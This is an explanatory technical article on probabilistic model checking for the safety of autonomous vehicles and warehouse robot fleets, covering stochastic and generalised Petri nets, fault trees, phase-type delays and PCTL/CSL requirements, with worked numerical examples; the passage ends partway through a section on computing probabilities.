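# Checking the safety of autonomous vehicles and robot fleets with stochastic Petri nets and probabilistic temporal logic

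## What probabilistic model checking is and why it is used for vehicles and robots

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for computing how likely a system is to behave in a given way. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model that includes random events and writes the behaviour of interest as a logical formula. Software then works through every state the model can reach and returns a number, such as the chance of a collision during a journey or the energy a robot uses in an hour. A stochastic Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from place to place after random delays. It is a convenient way to draw the model for a fleet because it can represent several vehicles acting at the same time.

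Suppose a warehouse operator runs robots that carry shelves. Occasionally a sensor or brake develops a fault. The robot's self-checks eventually find most faults, but the robot keeps moving until they do. The operator wants to know the probability that a robot moves with an undetected fault during an eight-hour shift, and whether a better monitor would be worth its price.

Ordinary model checking, from which probabilistic model checking grew, is little help here. It also explores a model of the system, but it only checks whether a property is true or false. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give two examples of such properties: no two threads of a program obtain a lock simultaneously, and a system always eventually acknowledges a request. For the warehouse, the corresponding property would be that no robot ever moves with an undetected fault. The operator already knows this is false, because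 hardware fails and monitors miss faults. The answer would be "no" whether the hazard occurred daily or once in a million hours. Tutorial slides for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, compare the requirement that failure never happens, which no real machine could meet, with the more realistic requirement that failure happens with probability below 0.1.

### Failure rates and exponential delays

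To compute a probability, the software needs to know how often things go wrong. This is usually given as the failure rate, λ, the expected number of failures per hour of operation among units that still work. If λ is constant, the time to failure follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and the probability that a unit survives to time t is e^(−λt). NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook on reliability, uses a rate of 0.01 per hour as an example. The mean time to failure is then 100 hours, but a unit has a 63% chance of failing before then, and half of all units fail within about 69 hours.

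With a constant failure rate, a unit that has run for 500 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This is convenient because the model need not record how old anything is, but the assumption doesn't hold when age affects the failure rate. NIST recommends the exponential distribution for the long flat part of the "bathtub curve", after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. It does not suit worn brakes or ageing batteries, although an engineer can approximate a changing rate by using a different constant rate for each week. Modellers often use exponential delays for repairs and journeys too, but these can fit poorly. A drive across a warehouse has a minimum duration, for example, while an exponential delay can be arbitrarily short.

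### Reliability, availability and safety

Engineers distinguish between reliability, availability and safety, which people often mix up in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

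A robot that halts whenever its monitor detects something odd is safe but unavailable while it stands in the aisle. If it halts five times a day and restarts within seconds, its availability is high but its reliability is low. If it never halts because the monitor is broken, it may be available all day and deliver shelves reliably, but it is unsafe because it could hit someone. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, its failures are only halts, and fail-safe if, to an acceptable extent, they are all minor. A fail-stop warehouse robot is usually also fail-safe, but a fail-stop car may not be, because it could halt in the fast lane of a motorway.

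The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in a Communications of the ACM column that reliability and safety sometimes conflict. An accident can result from the way components interact even when every component works as specified. A safety model therefore has to represent the dangerous situations themselves, not just count broken parts.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

Nearly all the models used in probabilistic model checking are Markov models, in which what happens next depends only on the present state. They differ in how they represent time and choice.

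A discrete-time Markov chain moves between states in steps. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a table with the probability of going from each state to each other one, and labels such as "hazard" on the states that matter. The probabilities out of every state add up to 1. For example, a driverless shuttle at a crossing without traffic lights can be in one of three states: waiting, crossed or conflict. Each second, a waiting shuttle keeps waiting with probability 0.7, crosses with probability 0.299 and gets into a conflict with another vehicle with probability 0.001. Once it has crossed or is in conflict, it stays in that state. If x is the probability that a waiting shuttle ever ends in conflict, then x = 0.001 + 0.7x, because the conflict happens either in this second or later, after more waiting. Solving this gives x = 1/300. Model checkers solve similar equations, one for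 each state, for models with millions of states. The chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, who develop the model checker PRISM, has a slightly larger example of a robot that wanders over a grid of six squares, one of them a hazard.

In a continuous-time Markov chain, rates replace the step probabilities. Each event that can happen in a state has an exponentially distributed delay, and the event with the shortest delay determines the next state. The warehouse robot fits this model well, with three states: working, moving with an undetected fault, and stopped for repair. In this example, which uses invented but plausible figures, faults occur at a rate of 0.01 per working hour, the monitor takes half an hour on average to detect one, and a repair takes two hours on average. The mean cycle is then 100 + 0.5 + 2 = 102.5 hours, and in the long run the robot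 spends 0.5/102.5 of its time, or about 0.49%, in the hazardous state of moving with an undetected fault.

A Markov decision process adds decisions, which neither chain has. In each state a controller picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the waiting shuttle can either creep forward, with the probabilities given above, or go at once, which takes it across with probability 0.995 and into a conflict with probability 0.005. A policy is a rule for picking the action. The policy of always creeping gives a conflict probability of 0.0033 and takes 3.3 seconds on average, while the policy of going at once gives 0.005 and takes one second.

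For models that include choices, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes two problems, verification and strategy synthesis. Verification establishes whether a requirement holds under every possible policy, while synthesis finds one policy under which it holds. If the requirement is a conflict probability of at most 0.004, the shuttle fails verification because the model allows it to go at once, but synthesis returns the policy of creeping, which meets the requirement.

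### From a description to a number

The engineer first writes a compact description of the system, as a Petri net or in a modelling language. The tool expands this into a Markov model by listing every reachable state and the probability or rate of every move between them. The engineer then writes the requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time, using PCTL for models that move in steps and CSL for models in continuous time. Finally, the tool either checks whether the probability meets a bound, such as "below 0.1", or computes the probability itself.

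Expanding the model into all its joint states is the computationally demanding step. Ten robots with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Non-probabilistic model checkers can sometimes avoid building the whole model, but PRISM's developers describe building it in full as the first step of probabilistic verification.

The calculation for the single robot can be done by hand. The probability that the robot moves with an undetected fault at some point in a shift is 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7%. For ten such robots that fail independently, the probability that at least one moves with an undetected fault during the shift is 55%.

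The operator can now compare monitors. The table adds a fast monitor, which detects a fault in three minutes on average, and a fast but oversensitive one, which also stops a healthy robot once every 50 working hours. Each stop takes the robot out of service for two hours, whether or not the fault was real.

| Monitor | Shift without any fault or stop | Time working | Time moving with undetected fault | Time stopped |
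|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 92.3% | 97.6% | 0.49% | 2.0% |
| Fast | 92.3% | 98.0% | 0.049% | 2.0% |
| Fast, with false alarms | 78.7% | 94.3% | 0.047% | 5.7% |

The first column measures reliability, the second availability and the third exposure to the hazard. The fast monitor cuts exposure tenfold. False alarms don't reduce that gain, but they worsen reliability and availability. The fast monitor doesn't change the 7.7%, because a fault found after three minutes has still gone undetected for three minutes. If the operator cares about faults that last longer than ten minutes, the formula has to include that time limit. With the slow monitor, 72% of faults last that long, compared with 4% with the fast one. Much of the skill in using the method is in choosing the formula, and a careless choice can make a good monitor look useless.

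### How it differs from road tests and simulation

Road testing exercises the real vehicle, with all the physics that a model leaves out. But serious accidents are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive an impractical distance to measure their frequency, and there are too many possible situations to test them all. Leveson's column cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. TCAS does a small part of what a self-driving car must do.

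Simulation is cheaper and can include rich detail, but each run is one sample. Schmidt, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Concurrent Networks*, describe a case from road traffic. Their protocol lets cars in an area without mobile coverage pass messages to whichever nearby car will leave the area first. In a traffic simulator it cut average waiting times by more than 40%. The simulations gave no formal proof of the protocol's properties, and for that reason the group turned to a stochastic Petri net of the same traffic. Model checking accounts for all runs of the model at once, the rare ones included, and where the model contains choices it finds the worst policy without anyone having to guess it. (A hybrid, statistical model checking, checks formulas on simulated runs and reports an estimate with a stated confidence.)

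Model checking analyses a model rather than the machine itself, so the 7.7% holds only for a model with three states and a failure rate that somebody chose. Avižienis and colleagues treat modelling and testing as complementary because the rates have to come from tests or failure records. Leveson is much harsher. In nearly every accident Leveson has examined, a probabilistic risk assessment had shown beforehand that the accident could not or would not happen. Leveson mainly criticises assessments that multiply the failure probabilities of separate hardware parts as if they were independent. A Markov model of a whole fleet can do better, since it can represent one robot's stop blocking another's path. But the objection also covers situations nobody thought of, and the fleet model cannot account for these because a state missing from the model contributes nothing to the result.

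### From randomised algorithms to robots

Stochastic Petri nets and probabilistic temporal logic developed separately. Carl Adam Petri introduced Petri nets in his 1962 doctoral dissertation to describe concurrent events, without probabilities. Researchers studying computer performance added random delays in the early 1980s. A survey of applications also titled *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how, later that decade, others worked out how to compute the probability that a program satisfies a temporal-logic formula. They wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, which had been difficult when several processes run at once. PCTL appeared in 1994 and CSL a few years later. CSL connected the two lines of work, because engineers already used continuous-time Markov chains to assess the dependability of computers and networks and could now state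 their questions precisely.

The survey sorts about 400 publications by field of application. Safety engineers first applied the method to fixed designs. One early study checked two airbag system designs against safety standards and traced the causes of the violations, and later studies dealt with railway infrastructure and vehicle guidance. In robotics, the emphasis has shifted from checking a given controller to computing one. One project put mobile robots in offices and care homes, where the robots' control software reran the analysis as their maps of the building changed. In a real-world trial with underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, a planner using probabilistic model checking produced better policies than those designed by hand.

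The survey needs some caution as evidence, because Kwiatkowska and colleagues build PRISM and took the 400 publications from PRISM's own bibliography. That bibliography shows where people have applied the method, but is less informative about where they tried it and gave up. The formulas in safety work tend to be simple, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that checking them can still take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low or there are many components. A fleet of vehicles with rare accidents has both problems. They also count machine-learned components among the open challenges. Researchers have begun to include the errors of neural-network perception in the model, and have tried this on controllers for mobile robots and on a system that manages the driver's attention in a car with shared control.

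## Stochastic Petri nets and how they represent a fleet

A Petri net is a graph with two kinds of node, places and transitions. Places (drawn as circles) hold tokens, and transitions (drawn as bars or boxes) move them. Arrows called arcs run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. In a net for a warehouse fleet, each robot can be a token, with one place for working robots and another for stopped ones. Three tokens in Working and none in Stopped mean all three robots are running. A marking is the number of tokens in each place, and each marking is one state of the model.

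Every arc has a weight, which is 1 unless the drawing shows another number. A transition is enabled if each place with an arc leading to it holds at least as many tokens as that arc's weight. An enabled transition can fire, which removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places its outgoing arcs lead to, with each arc's weight giving the number removed or added. For example, if a heavy shelf takes two robots to lift, the arc from Idle to the transition "lift" has weight 2, so one idle robot is not enough to enable "lift". Let I(t,p) be the weight of the arc from place p to transition t, and O(t,p) the weight of the arc from t to p, with 0 where there is no arc. Firing t changes the number of tokens in p from m(p) to m(p) − I(t,p) + O(t,p).

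Each extra robot is only an extra token, so the drawing stays the same size as the fleet grows, but the number of markings increases. In *Petri Nets in Performance Analysis*, Ajmone Marsan, Bobbio and Donatelli model two servers that travel round four queues of customers. The same net has 312 markings with one customer per queue and 74,382 with six.

### Random delays and the race

A plain Petri net specifies what can happen but not when. A stochastic Petri net adds a rate to each transition. In effect, every enabled transition has a timer that counts down from a random delay, drawn from an exponential distribution with that transition's rate. The transition whose timer reaches zero first fires, and modellers call this a race.

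Suppose a crew is repairing one robot at a rate of 0.5 per hour, while two other robots are working and fail at a combined rate of 0.02 per hour. The time until the first of these events is exponential with rate 0.52, so it averages 1.92 hours. The repair comes before the next failure with probability 0.5/0.52, or 96%. In general, the probability that a transition fires first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates of all enabled transitions.

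Exponential delays are memoryless, so the model does not need to record how long any timer has been running. The net is therefore equivalent to a continuous-time Markov chain with one state per marking, where each move between states occurs at the rate of the transition that causes it.

If a place holds several tokens, the modeller must choose how they affect the transition's rate. With "infinite-server" timing, the rate is multiplied by the number of tokens. This suits failures, since three working robots together fail three times as often as one. With "single-server" timing, the rate stays the same however many tokens are waiting, which suits a single repair crew. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so has large effects. Giving repairs infinite-server timing, for example, would in effect add a new crew for every robot that broke down.

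### Events that take no time

Some events are very fast compared with the rest of the model. A monitor that checks a robot's sensors might take one second, a rate of 3,600 per hour, while the robot fails at 0.01 per hour. Equations that combine such different rates are called stiff, and software has trouble solving them accurately. The rates of exponential transitions also combine how long a choice takes with how likely each outcome is. Ajmone Marsan and colleagues give the example of a decision that takes 0.0001 time units and goes one way 99% of the time. The modeller has to represent it by two racing transitions with rates of 9,900 and 100, and neither rate directly gives the delay or the probability.

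A generalised stochastic Petri net (GSPN) solves both problems by adding immediate transitions, which fire in zero time and always before any timed transition. Haddad and Moreaux, in *Stochastic Petri Nets*, call this the standard model among stochastic nets. It has three further features:

- Each immediate transition has a weight. If several are enabled, the probability that a given one fires is its weight divided by the sum of their weights.
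- Immediate transitions can have different priorities, and only those with the highest priority are enabled. In the model of travelling servers, "serve" has priority over "move on", so a server that arrives at a queue with a waiting customer always serves one before it travels on.
- An inhibitor arc, drawn with a small circle at its end, disables a transition when a place holds too many tokens. With weight 1, the transition can fire only while the place is empty.

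A marking that enables an immediate transition is called vanishing, because the net leaves it at once. All other markings are called tangible, and only these become states of the Markov chain.

Costelha and Lima, in *Modelling, Analysis and Execution of Robotic Tasks using Petri Nets*, use GSPNs for robots that play soccer. A statement such as "the robot has the ball" has one place and its negation has another, and exactly one of the two holds a token. Actions are timed transitions. Grabbing the ball moves the token from "does not have the ball" to "has the ball", but only if the robot sees the ball and is near it. The robot can then carry the ball towards the goal or shoot at once. These two options are immediate transitions, each with a probability. Costelha and Lima suggest changing these probabilities during a match, so that a team losing near the end shoots more often.

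One robot model has separate small nets for the ball, the robot's position and each action, joined by treating places with the same name as one place. In the same way, one engineer can model a fleet's robots and another its repair crew, as long as both use the same name for the place where stopped robots wait.

### The three-robot example

Three identical robots work in a warehouse, and each working robot fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour. A monitor detects the fault immediately with probability 0.99, and the robot stops. Otherwise the monitor never detects the fault and the robot keeps moving, which is the hazard. The monitors compared earlier, by contrast, took some time to find a fault. One crew repairs stopped robots one at a time, at a rate of 0.5 per hour.

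The net has four places, Working, Checking, Stopped and Hazard, and starts with three tokens in Working. It has four transitions:

| Transition | From | To | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Working | Checking | 0.01 per hour for each working robot |
| Catch | Checking | Stopped | Immediate, weight 99 |
| Miss | Checking | Hazard | Immediate, weight 1 |
| Repair | Stopped | Working | 0.5 per hour in total |

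Inhibitor arcs from Hazard to "fail" and "repair" disable both timed transitions once Hazard holds a token. The marking is then absorbing, meaning the net never leaves it.

The derivation of the Markov chain starts with all three robots working. Only "fail" is enabled, with a rate of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 per hour. When it fires, one token moves to Checking. The new marking is vanishing because "catch" and "miss" are both enabled, so the net leaves it immediately, with probability 0.99 for a stopped robot and 0.01 for the hazard. Removing the vanishing marking gives two direct moves, to a stopped robot at 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 per hour and to the hazard at 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 per hour. The same calculation with two working robots and with one gives the rest of the chain.

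| Marking | Working | Stopped | Rate of repair | Rate of another robot stopping | Rate of reaching the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 3 | 0 | – | 0.0297 | 0.0003 |
| One stopped | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |
| Two stopped | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| All stopped | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Hazard | – | – | – | – | – |

The net can reach three hazard markings, because zero, one or two of the other robots may be stopped when the monitor misses a fault. We can treat them as one state in the chain, because nothing happens after any of them and we only need to know whether the hazard has occurred.

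The hazard becomes less likely as more robots stop, and it cannot occur when all three have stopped. In that marking, the fleet is safe but useless to the operator, like the robot that halts at every odd reading.

Making the hazard absorbing is a standard way to compute the probability that an event first happens before a deadline. Ajmone Marsan and colleagues use it to find how soon all their servers are first busy at the same queue. The probability that Hazard holds a token after eight hours equals the probability that some robot moved with an undetected fault during the shift. But the absorbing marking makes long-run averages meaningless, since the fleet is certain to end there eventually. To find the share of time that robots are available over a year, an operator needs a version in which somebody finds and fixes the missed faults.

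### When no weights decide between immediate transitions

If the modeller deleted the weights 99 and 1, the net would still determine which markings are possible, but not how likely they are. The probability of the hazard in an eight-hour shift could be anything from zero, if the monitor caught every fault, to 21%, if it caught none. In this case the modeller can restore the weights, because an engineer can measure the monitor's detection rate.

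Weights work less well when immediate transitions interact. *A Semantics for Every GSPN?*, by Eisentraut, Hermanns and colleagues, shows the difficulty with a small net, adapted here to a warehouse. A robot has just stopped and the crew is free. The immediate transition "log" enters the fault in the control room's system, while the immediate transition "inspect" sends the crew on a routine inspection. Once the fault is logged, a third immediate transition, "dispatch", can send the crew to the robot instead.

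The order in which "log" and "inspect" fire matters, even though they do not compete for any token, because "inspect" and "dispatch" both need the crew. If "inspect" fires first, it takes the crew and "dispatch" cannot fire. If "log" fires first, either "inspect" or "dispatch" can take the crew. Both "log" and "inspect" take no time, but their order affects what the crew does for the next few hours. Modellers call such a net confused.

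Suppose all three transitions have weight 1. "Log" fires before "inspect" with probability 1/2, and then "dispatch" fires with probability 1/2, so the crew goes to the robot with probability 1/4. If the modeller adds detail by splitting "log" into two immediate steps, "record" and "forward", each with weight 1, the probability drops to 1/8, even though nothing has changed in the warehouse and the new steps add no time.

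The usual way to avoid this is to apply weights only among transitions that can conflict. "Inspect" and "dispatch" would form one group and "log" another. The extra step then no longer distorts the probabilities, but the net doesn't specify whether "log" or "inspect" fires first. It therefore has no single Markov chain, and researchers traditionally excluded such nets from analysis as ill-defined.

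In 2013 Eisentraut and colleagues proposed interpreting these nets as Markov automata instead of excluding them. A Markov automaton can contain open choices as well as probabilities and exponential delays. Each marking of the net is a state. Timed transitions race as before, weights set the probabilities within a group, and the choice between groups stays open. An analysis computes the smallest and largest probability over all ways of resolving the open choices. In the warehouse, the probability that the crew goes to the stopped robot ranges from 0, if "inspect" always fires first, to 1/2, if "log" does. Splitting "log" into two steps leaves both numbers unchanged.

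Eisentraut and colleagues prove that their interpretation agrees with the traditional one wherever the traditional one works, provided the number of tokens in each place is limited. The three-robot net with its weights therefore has the same probabilities under both interpretations. Their interpretation also covers loops of immediate transitions, which older methods excluded because the net could repeat them forever without time passing.

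The drawback is that the engineer may get a wide range instead of a single number, and the calculations are harder. Eisentraut and colleagues use linear programming for expected times, and for deadlines they need methods that divide time into small steps. The old restrictions can also be useful, because an engineer who has forgotten a priority may prefer an error message to a range of probabilities. Amparore, Balbo and colleagues, in *30 years of GreatSPN*, a history of a leading tool for these nets, describe confused models as a danger and explain how software came to help users avoid them. But Eisentraut and colleagues point out that several published translations from design languages such as UML produce GSPNs without checking for confusion, so even a careful engineer can end up with an ill-defined net.

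An open choice is most useful when it represents a real decision or something nobody knows. Bamberg (2012, *Non-Deterministic Generalised Stochastic Petri Nets*) argues for allowing both weighted and open choices in one net, because an earlier translation made every immediate choice open and so lost the information in the weights. A fleet model could then keep the measured 99-to-1 odds for the monitor and leave open which job the crew takes first.

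### Coloured nets and activity networks

Tokens in a GSPN are interchangeable, so the three-robot example has only four safe markings, although three distinct robots could be working or stopped in eight ways. If one robot is older and fails twice as often, the model has to record which one has stopped. Coloured nets attach data to tokens, such as a robot's identity or type, so one net can still represent the whole fleet without a separate copy for every kind of robot.

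Colours make the drawing compact but do not by themselves make the Markov chain smaller. If all three robots differ, the chain needs all eight safe markings. Amparore and colleagues describe stochastic well-formed nets, which restrict how the modeller may define colours so that software can detect symmetries automatically. If the three robots behave identically, the software can merge the eight markings back into four.

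Stochastic activity networks add another kind of flexibility. Sanders and Meyer's *Stochastic Activity Networks* traces their use to the mid-1980s. "Activities" replace transitions, and the modeller can attach functions, called gates, that test or change the marking in almost any way. Domenici's lecture slides list the main additions as random outcomes and user-defined enabling conditions and firing rules. In the three-robot example, "fail" could be a single activity with two outcomes. A gate on the bad outcome could empty all the other places, so the model would have one hazard marking from the start.

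The drawback is that the drawing no longer shows the whole model, because part of the behaviour is in the functions. GreatSPN's developers instead left out features such as arcs whose weights depend on the marking, so that they could keep using the analysis methods for ordinary Petri nets. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what users could model.

### Fault trees as Petri nets

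Many safety engineers use fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine into a system failure. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate fails when at least one has. Dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on history. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. A spare gate switches to a spare part when the one in use fails, and a functional dependency makes one failure cause others.

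These additions make the trees ambiguous. For example, a robot loses its position if either its camera or its power supply fails. Losing position while the power is on is dangerous because the robot keeps moving, whereas a robot without power stands still. The engineer therefore draws a priority-AND gate that fails if the position is lost before the power. A power failure causes both events at once, and the diagram does not specify which gate it reaches first. If it reaches the OR gate for the position first, the priority-AND gate fails, but if it reaches the priority-AND gate first, that gate records the power failure as the earlier event and can never fail afterwards.

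*One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) resolves such questions by translating the tree into a GSPN. Each component becomes a place and timed transitions that mark it as failed, and each gate becomes a small group of places and immediate transitions. The answer then depends on which immediate transition fires first. If every gate has a lower priority than its inputs, failures spread upwards level by level, and the priority-AND gate in the example fails. With equal priorities, both orders are possible.

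Junges and colleagues reproduce five interpretations of dynamic fault trees, four from earlier work and one new, by changing only the priorities and grouping of immediate transitions. All five can be distinguished by the order in which failures spread, when functional dependencies take effect, and how the model resolves ties. A tie can occur, for example, if a power surge destroys the cameras of two robots and there is only one spare. Some interpretations assign the spare at random with equal odds, and others leave the choice open. In one of their small examples, the results differ significantly depending on which rule applies, so two tools can give different failure probabilities for the same diagram even if neither has a bug.

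The net grows in proportion to the size of the tree, if the number of inputs per gate is limited. One benchmark tree with 107 nodes became a net with 273 places and 303 transitions, and all the translations took less than a second. But the Markov chain behind the net can still be enormous. The translation also leaves out repairs. Each transition fires at most once and a failed part stays failed, so these nets can't represent the three-robot fleet with its repair crew.

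### A battery that lasts almost exactly eight hours

All the timed transitions so far have exponential delays, which can fit real durations badly. Suppose a robot's battery lasts eight hours, give or take a few minutes. An exponential delay with a mean of eight hours also has a standard deviation of eight hours. It gives a 39% chance that a full battery runs flat within four hours, and a 14% chance that it lasts more than sixteen. A fleet model with such batteries would strand robots in the aisles early in the shift, and the computed risk would be a poor estimate of the real one.

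Deterministic and stochastic Petri nets allow fixed delays alongside exponential ones, so the modeller can enter eight hours directly. They permit at most one enabled fixed-delay transition in any marking, which keeps the analysis manageable. One robot with one battery meets this condition, but three robots working at the same time do not, because each has its own battery. A related class of nets allows delays with any distribution, which would cover the few minutes of variation, but it has the same restriction.

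With fixed delays, it also matters whether an interrupted timer restarts or resumes. If a robot with an eight-hour battery stops for repair after five hours, the battery could have either three or eight hours left when the robot returns. With an exponential delay, this makes no difference to the model. For other delays, Ajmone Marsan and colleagues distinguish several rules. Under "enabling memory" the timer restarts after an interruption, which is right if the crew swaps the battery. Under "age memory" it continues from where it stopped, which is right if the crew leaves the battery alone. Deterministic and stochastic Petri nets allow only enabling memory for their fixed delays, so they would give the robot a full battery after every repair.

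The other approach is to build the delay from several exponential stages. A chain of k places replaces the single place for a working robot, and the robot's token moves along the chain as the battery drains. Each stage has a mean of 8/k hours, so the mean total is still eight hours. The standard deviation of an exponential delay equals its mean, so each stage has a variance of (8/k)². Variances of independent delays add, so the total variance is k × (8/k)² = 64/k. The standard deviation is therefore 8/√k hours, or 1/√k of the mean. The token's position in the chain shows roughly how long the robot has been running, but the stages need not correspond to anything inside the battery.

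The last column of the table counts the ways in which three identical working robots can be spread over the stages.

| Stages | Standard deviation | Chance of running flat within four hours | Combinations of charge for three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 39% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 14% | 20 |
| 16 | 2 hours | 0.8% | 816 |
| 64 | 1 hour | 0.00004% | 45,760 |

Four stages remove much of the error and sixteen remove most of it, but halving the spread takes four times as many stages. A standard deviation of fifteen minutes would need 1,024 stages, and three robots would then have about 179 million combinations of charge, not counting failures and repairs.

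Rearranging the stages cannot reduce the number needed. Delays made from exponential stages are called phase-type, and they can include branches and loops as well as simple chains. O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, reports a proof by Aldous and Shepp that, for a given number of stages, a simple chain of equal stages has the smallest possible spread relative to its mean.

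Stages work for several robots at once and with either memory rule. If the crew swaps the battery, a repaired robot returns to the first stage. If the crew keeps the old battery, the net needs a separate place for stopped robots at each stage, so that the token can return to the stage it left. Ajmone Marsan and colleagues describe a tool called ESP that takes a net with phase-type delays and a memory rule for each transition, and automatically builds the larger Markov chain.

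## Stating safety requirements in PCTL and CSL

Before software can check a requirement such as "the robots should hardly ever be dangerous", engineers must specify which markings count as dangerous, over what period, and what probability is acceptable. They write this in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) for models in discrete time, and in continuous stochastic logic (CSL) for models in continuous time, such as the three-robot net.

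### State formulas and path formulas

Both logics start from labels, such as "hazard" or "all_working", which the modeller attaches to markings. A state formula is true or false in a single state. The simplest state formula is a label, and larger ones combine labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒). A path formula is true or false of a path, meaning one complete run of the model from state to state. PCTL has these path formulas:

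- Next, X φ: φ holds in the state after the first move.
- Until, φ U ψ: the path reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in every state before it.
- Bounded until, φ U≤k ψ: the same, but the path must reach ψ within k steps.
- Eventually, F φ: the path reaches a state where φ holds. This is short for "true U φ", and it can also have a bound.
- Always, G φ: φ holds in every state of the path, so the path never reaches ¬φ.

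The starting state counts as part of the path. If φ already holds there, F φ is true at once.

The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula by bounding its probability. P≤0.01 [F hazard] is true in a state if the paths that start there and reach a hazard have a total probability of at most 0.01. The query P=? [F hazard] returns the probability itself. (A similar operator, R, bounds the average of a reward.)

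Safety formulas are often simple. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) models an underwater robot that turns valves as a Markov chain and states the requirement in PCTL. Checking the requirement then means computing the probability of reaching states with labels such as "unsafe", "failure" or "success".

PCTL requires a P directly around every temporal operator. PRISM's property language, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe in their 2022 review, also allows several temporal operators inside one P. An engineer can then compute the probability of G (stopped ⇒ F working), which means that every stop eventually ends. PRISM turns such a formula into an automaton and combines it with the model. For decision processes, the amount of computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas it grows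 only linearly for formulas with a single temporal operator.

### Steps and hours

CSL has the same operators, but its bounds measure time. F≤100 hazard means "a hazard occurs within 100 steps" in PCTL and "a hazard occurs within 100 hours" in CSL, if the model's rates are per hour. People often confuse the two, which are written identically.

Suppose an engineer analysing the three-robot example ignores the delays and keeps only the order of events, so that each failure or repair is one step. Every failure needs a repair, so 100 steps contain about 50 failures. The monitor misses each failure with probability 0.01, so the probability of a hazard within 100 steps is about 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. But those 100 steps take about 1,700 hours on average. The probability of a hazard within 100 hours is only 2.9%, as calculated below.

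A step can also stand for a fixed length of time. In the shuttle example it was one second, so F≤100 conflict covers 100 seconds. If the engineer refines the model to half-second steps, every step bound has to double.

Sometimes a step has no fixed length. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) compile the control program of an autonomous agent into a Markov model for PRISM. Each step is one reasoning cycle, in which the agent updates its beliefs, selects plans and executes their next actions. The programmer enters the mean and variance of the number of cycles an action takes to return a result. A deadline of ten steps therefore means ten cycles, and the verification result can support a claim in seconds only after someone measures how long a cycle takes.

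### Four fleet requirements as formulas

The table translates four requirements into CSL, with time in hours.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| No collision within an eight-hour shift | P≤0.0001 [F≤8 collision] |
| After a fault, a safe stop before a second fault | fault ⇒ P≥0.999 [¬second_fault U safe_stop] |
| After a stop, full recovery within eight hours | stopped ⇒ P≥0.95 [F≤8 all_working] |
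| At least two robots working in the long run | S≥0.99 [two_working] |

The collision requirement could equally be written as P≥0.9999 [G≤8 ¬collision]. The three-robot net has no marking for a collision, only one for a robot that moves with an undetected fault, so an engineer using that net would have to bound the probability of that hazard instead. That probability is about 0.0024 over a shift.

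The until formula for the safe stop requires the robot to reach a safe stop without a second fault on the way. Suppose second faults occur at a rate of 0.02 per hour. A robot that takes one minute on average to stop has a stopping rate of 60 per hour, so it stops before a second fault with probability 60/60.02, or 0.9997. If it first has to drive to a parking bay, which takes ten minutes on average, the probability is 6/6.02, or 0.9967, and the requirement fails.

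The formulas for the safe stop and for recovery have to hold in every state the fleet can reach, which the engineer can express by wrapping each one in P≥1 [G (…)]. This makes the recovery requirement stricter than it may appear. In the three-robot example, the probability that all robots are working within eight hours is 97.5% if one robot is stopped, about 90% if two are, and 75% if all three are. The fleet therefore fails the requirement, even though two or more robots are stopped only about 0.2% of the time. An operator who only cares about the usual case should write a different formula, for example one that applies when exactly one robot is stopped.

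The recovery requirement needs the implication and the surrounding G so that the eight hours start when a robot stops. Without them, the formula is P≥0.95 [F≤8 all_working], which could be mistaken for "the fleet recovers within eight hours with probability at least 0.95". All three robots work in the initial marking, so the path formula is true immediately when checked there, and the probability is 1 even if the warehouse has no repair crew.

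The fourth formula uses the steady-state operator S, which CSL adds to the operators of PCTL. S≥0.99 [two_working] is true if, in the long run, the fleet spends at least 99% of its time in markings with two or more working robots. On the three-robot net, this share is zero because the hazard marking is absorbing. If the monitor caught every fault, the share would be 99.8%. An S formula does not limit how long a single outage can last, so a long-run availability of 99% allows one 87-hour breakdown every year.

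### How software computes the probabilities

A model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. It finds the states where the innermost state formulas hold, labels those states accordingly, and uses the labels to evaluate the next operator. *Stochastic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2007) gives an overview of the methods for discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains.

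Checking the next and bounded until operators takes only repeated multiplication. For the shuttle that creeps forward, let x(k) be the probability of a conflict within k steps. Then x(0) = 0 and x(k) = 0.001 + 0.7 × x(k − 1), which gives 0.001 after one second, 0.0017 after two and 0.00219 after three. A formula with a bound of k requires k rounds of this calculation for every state.

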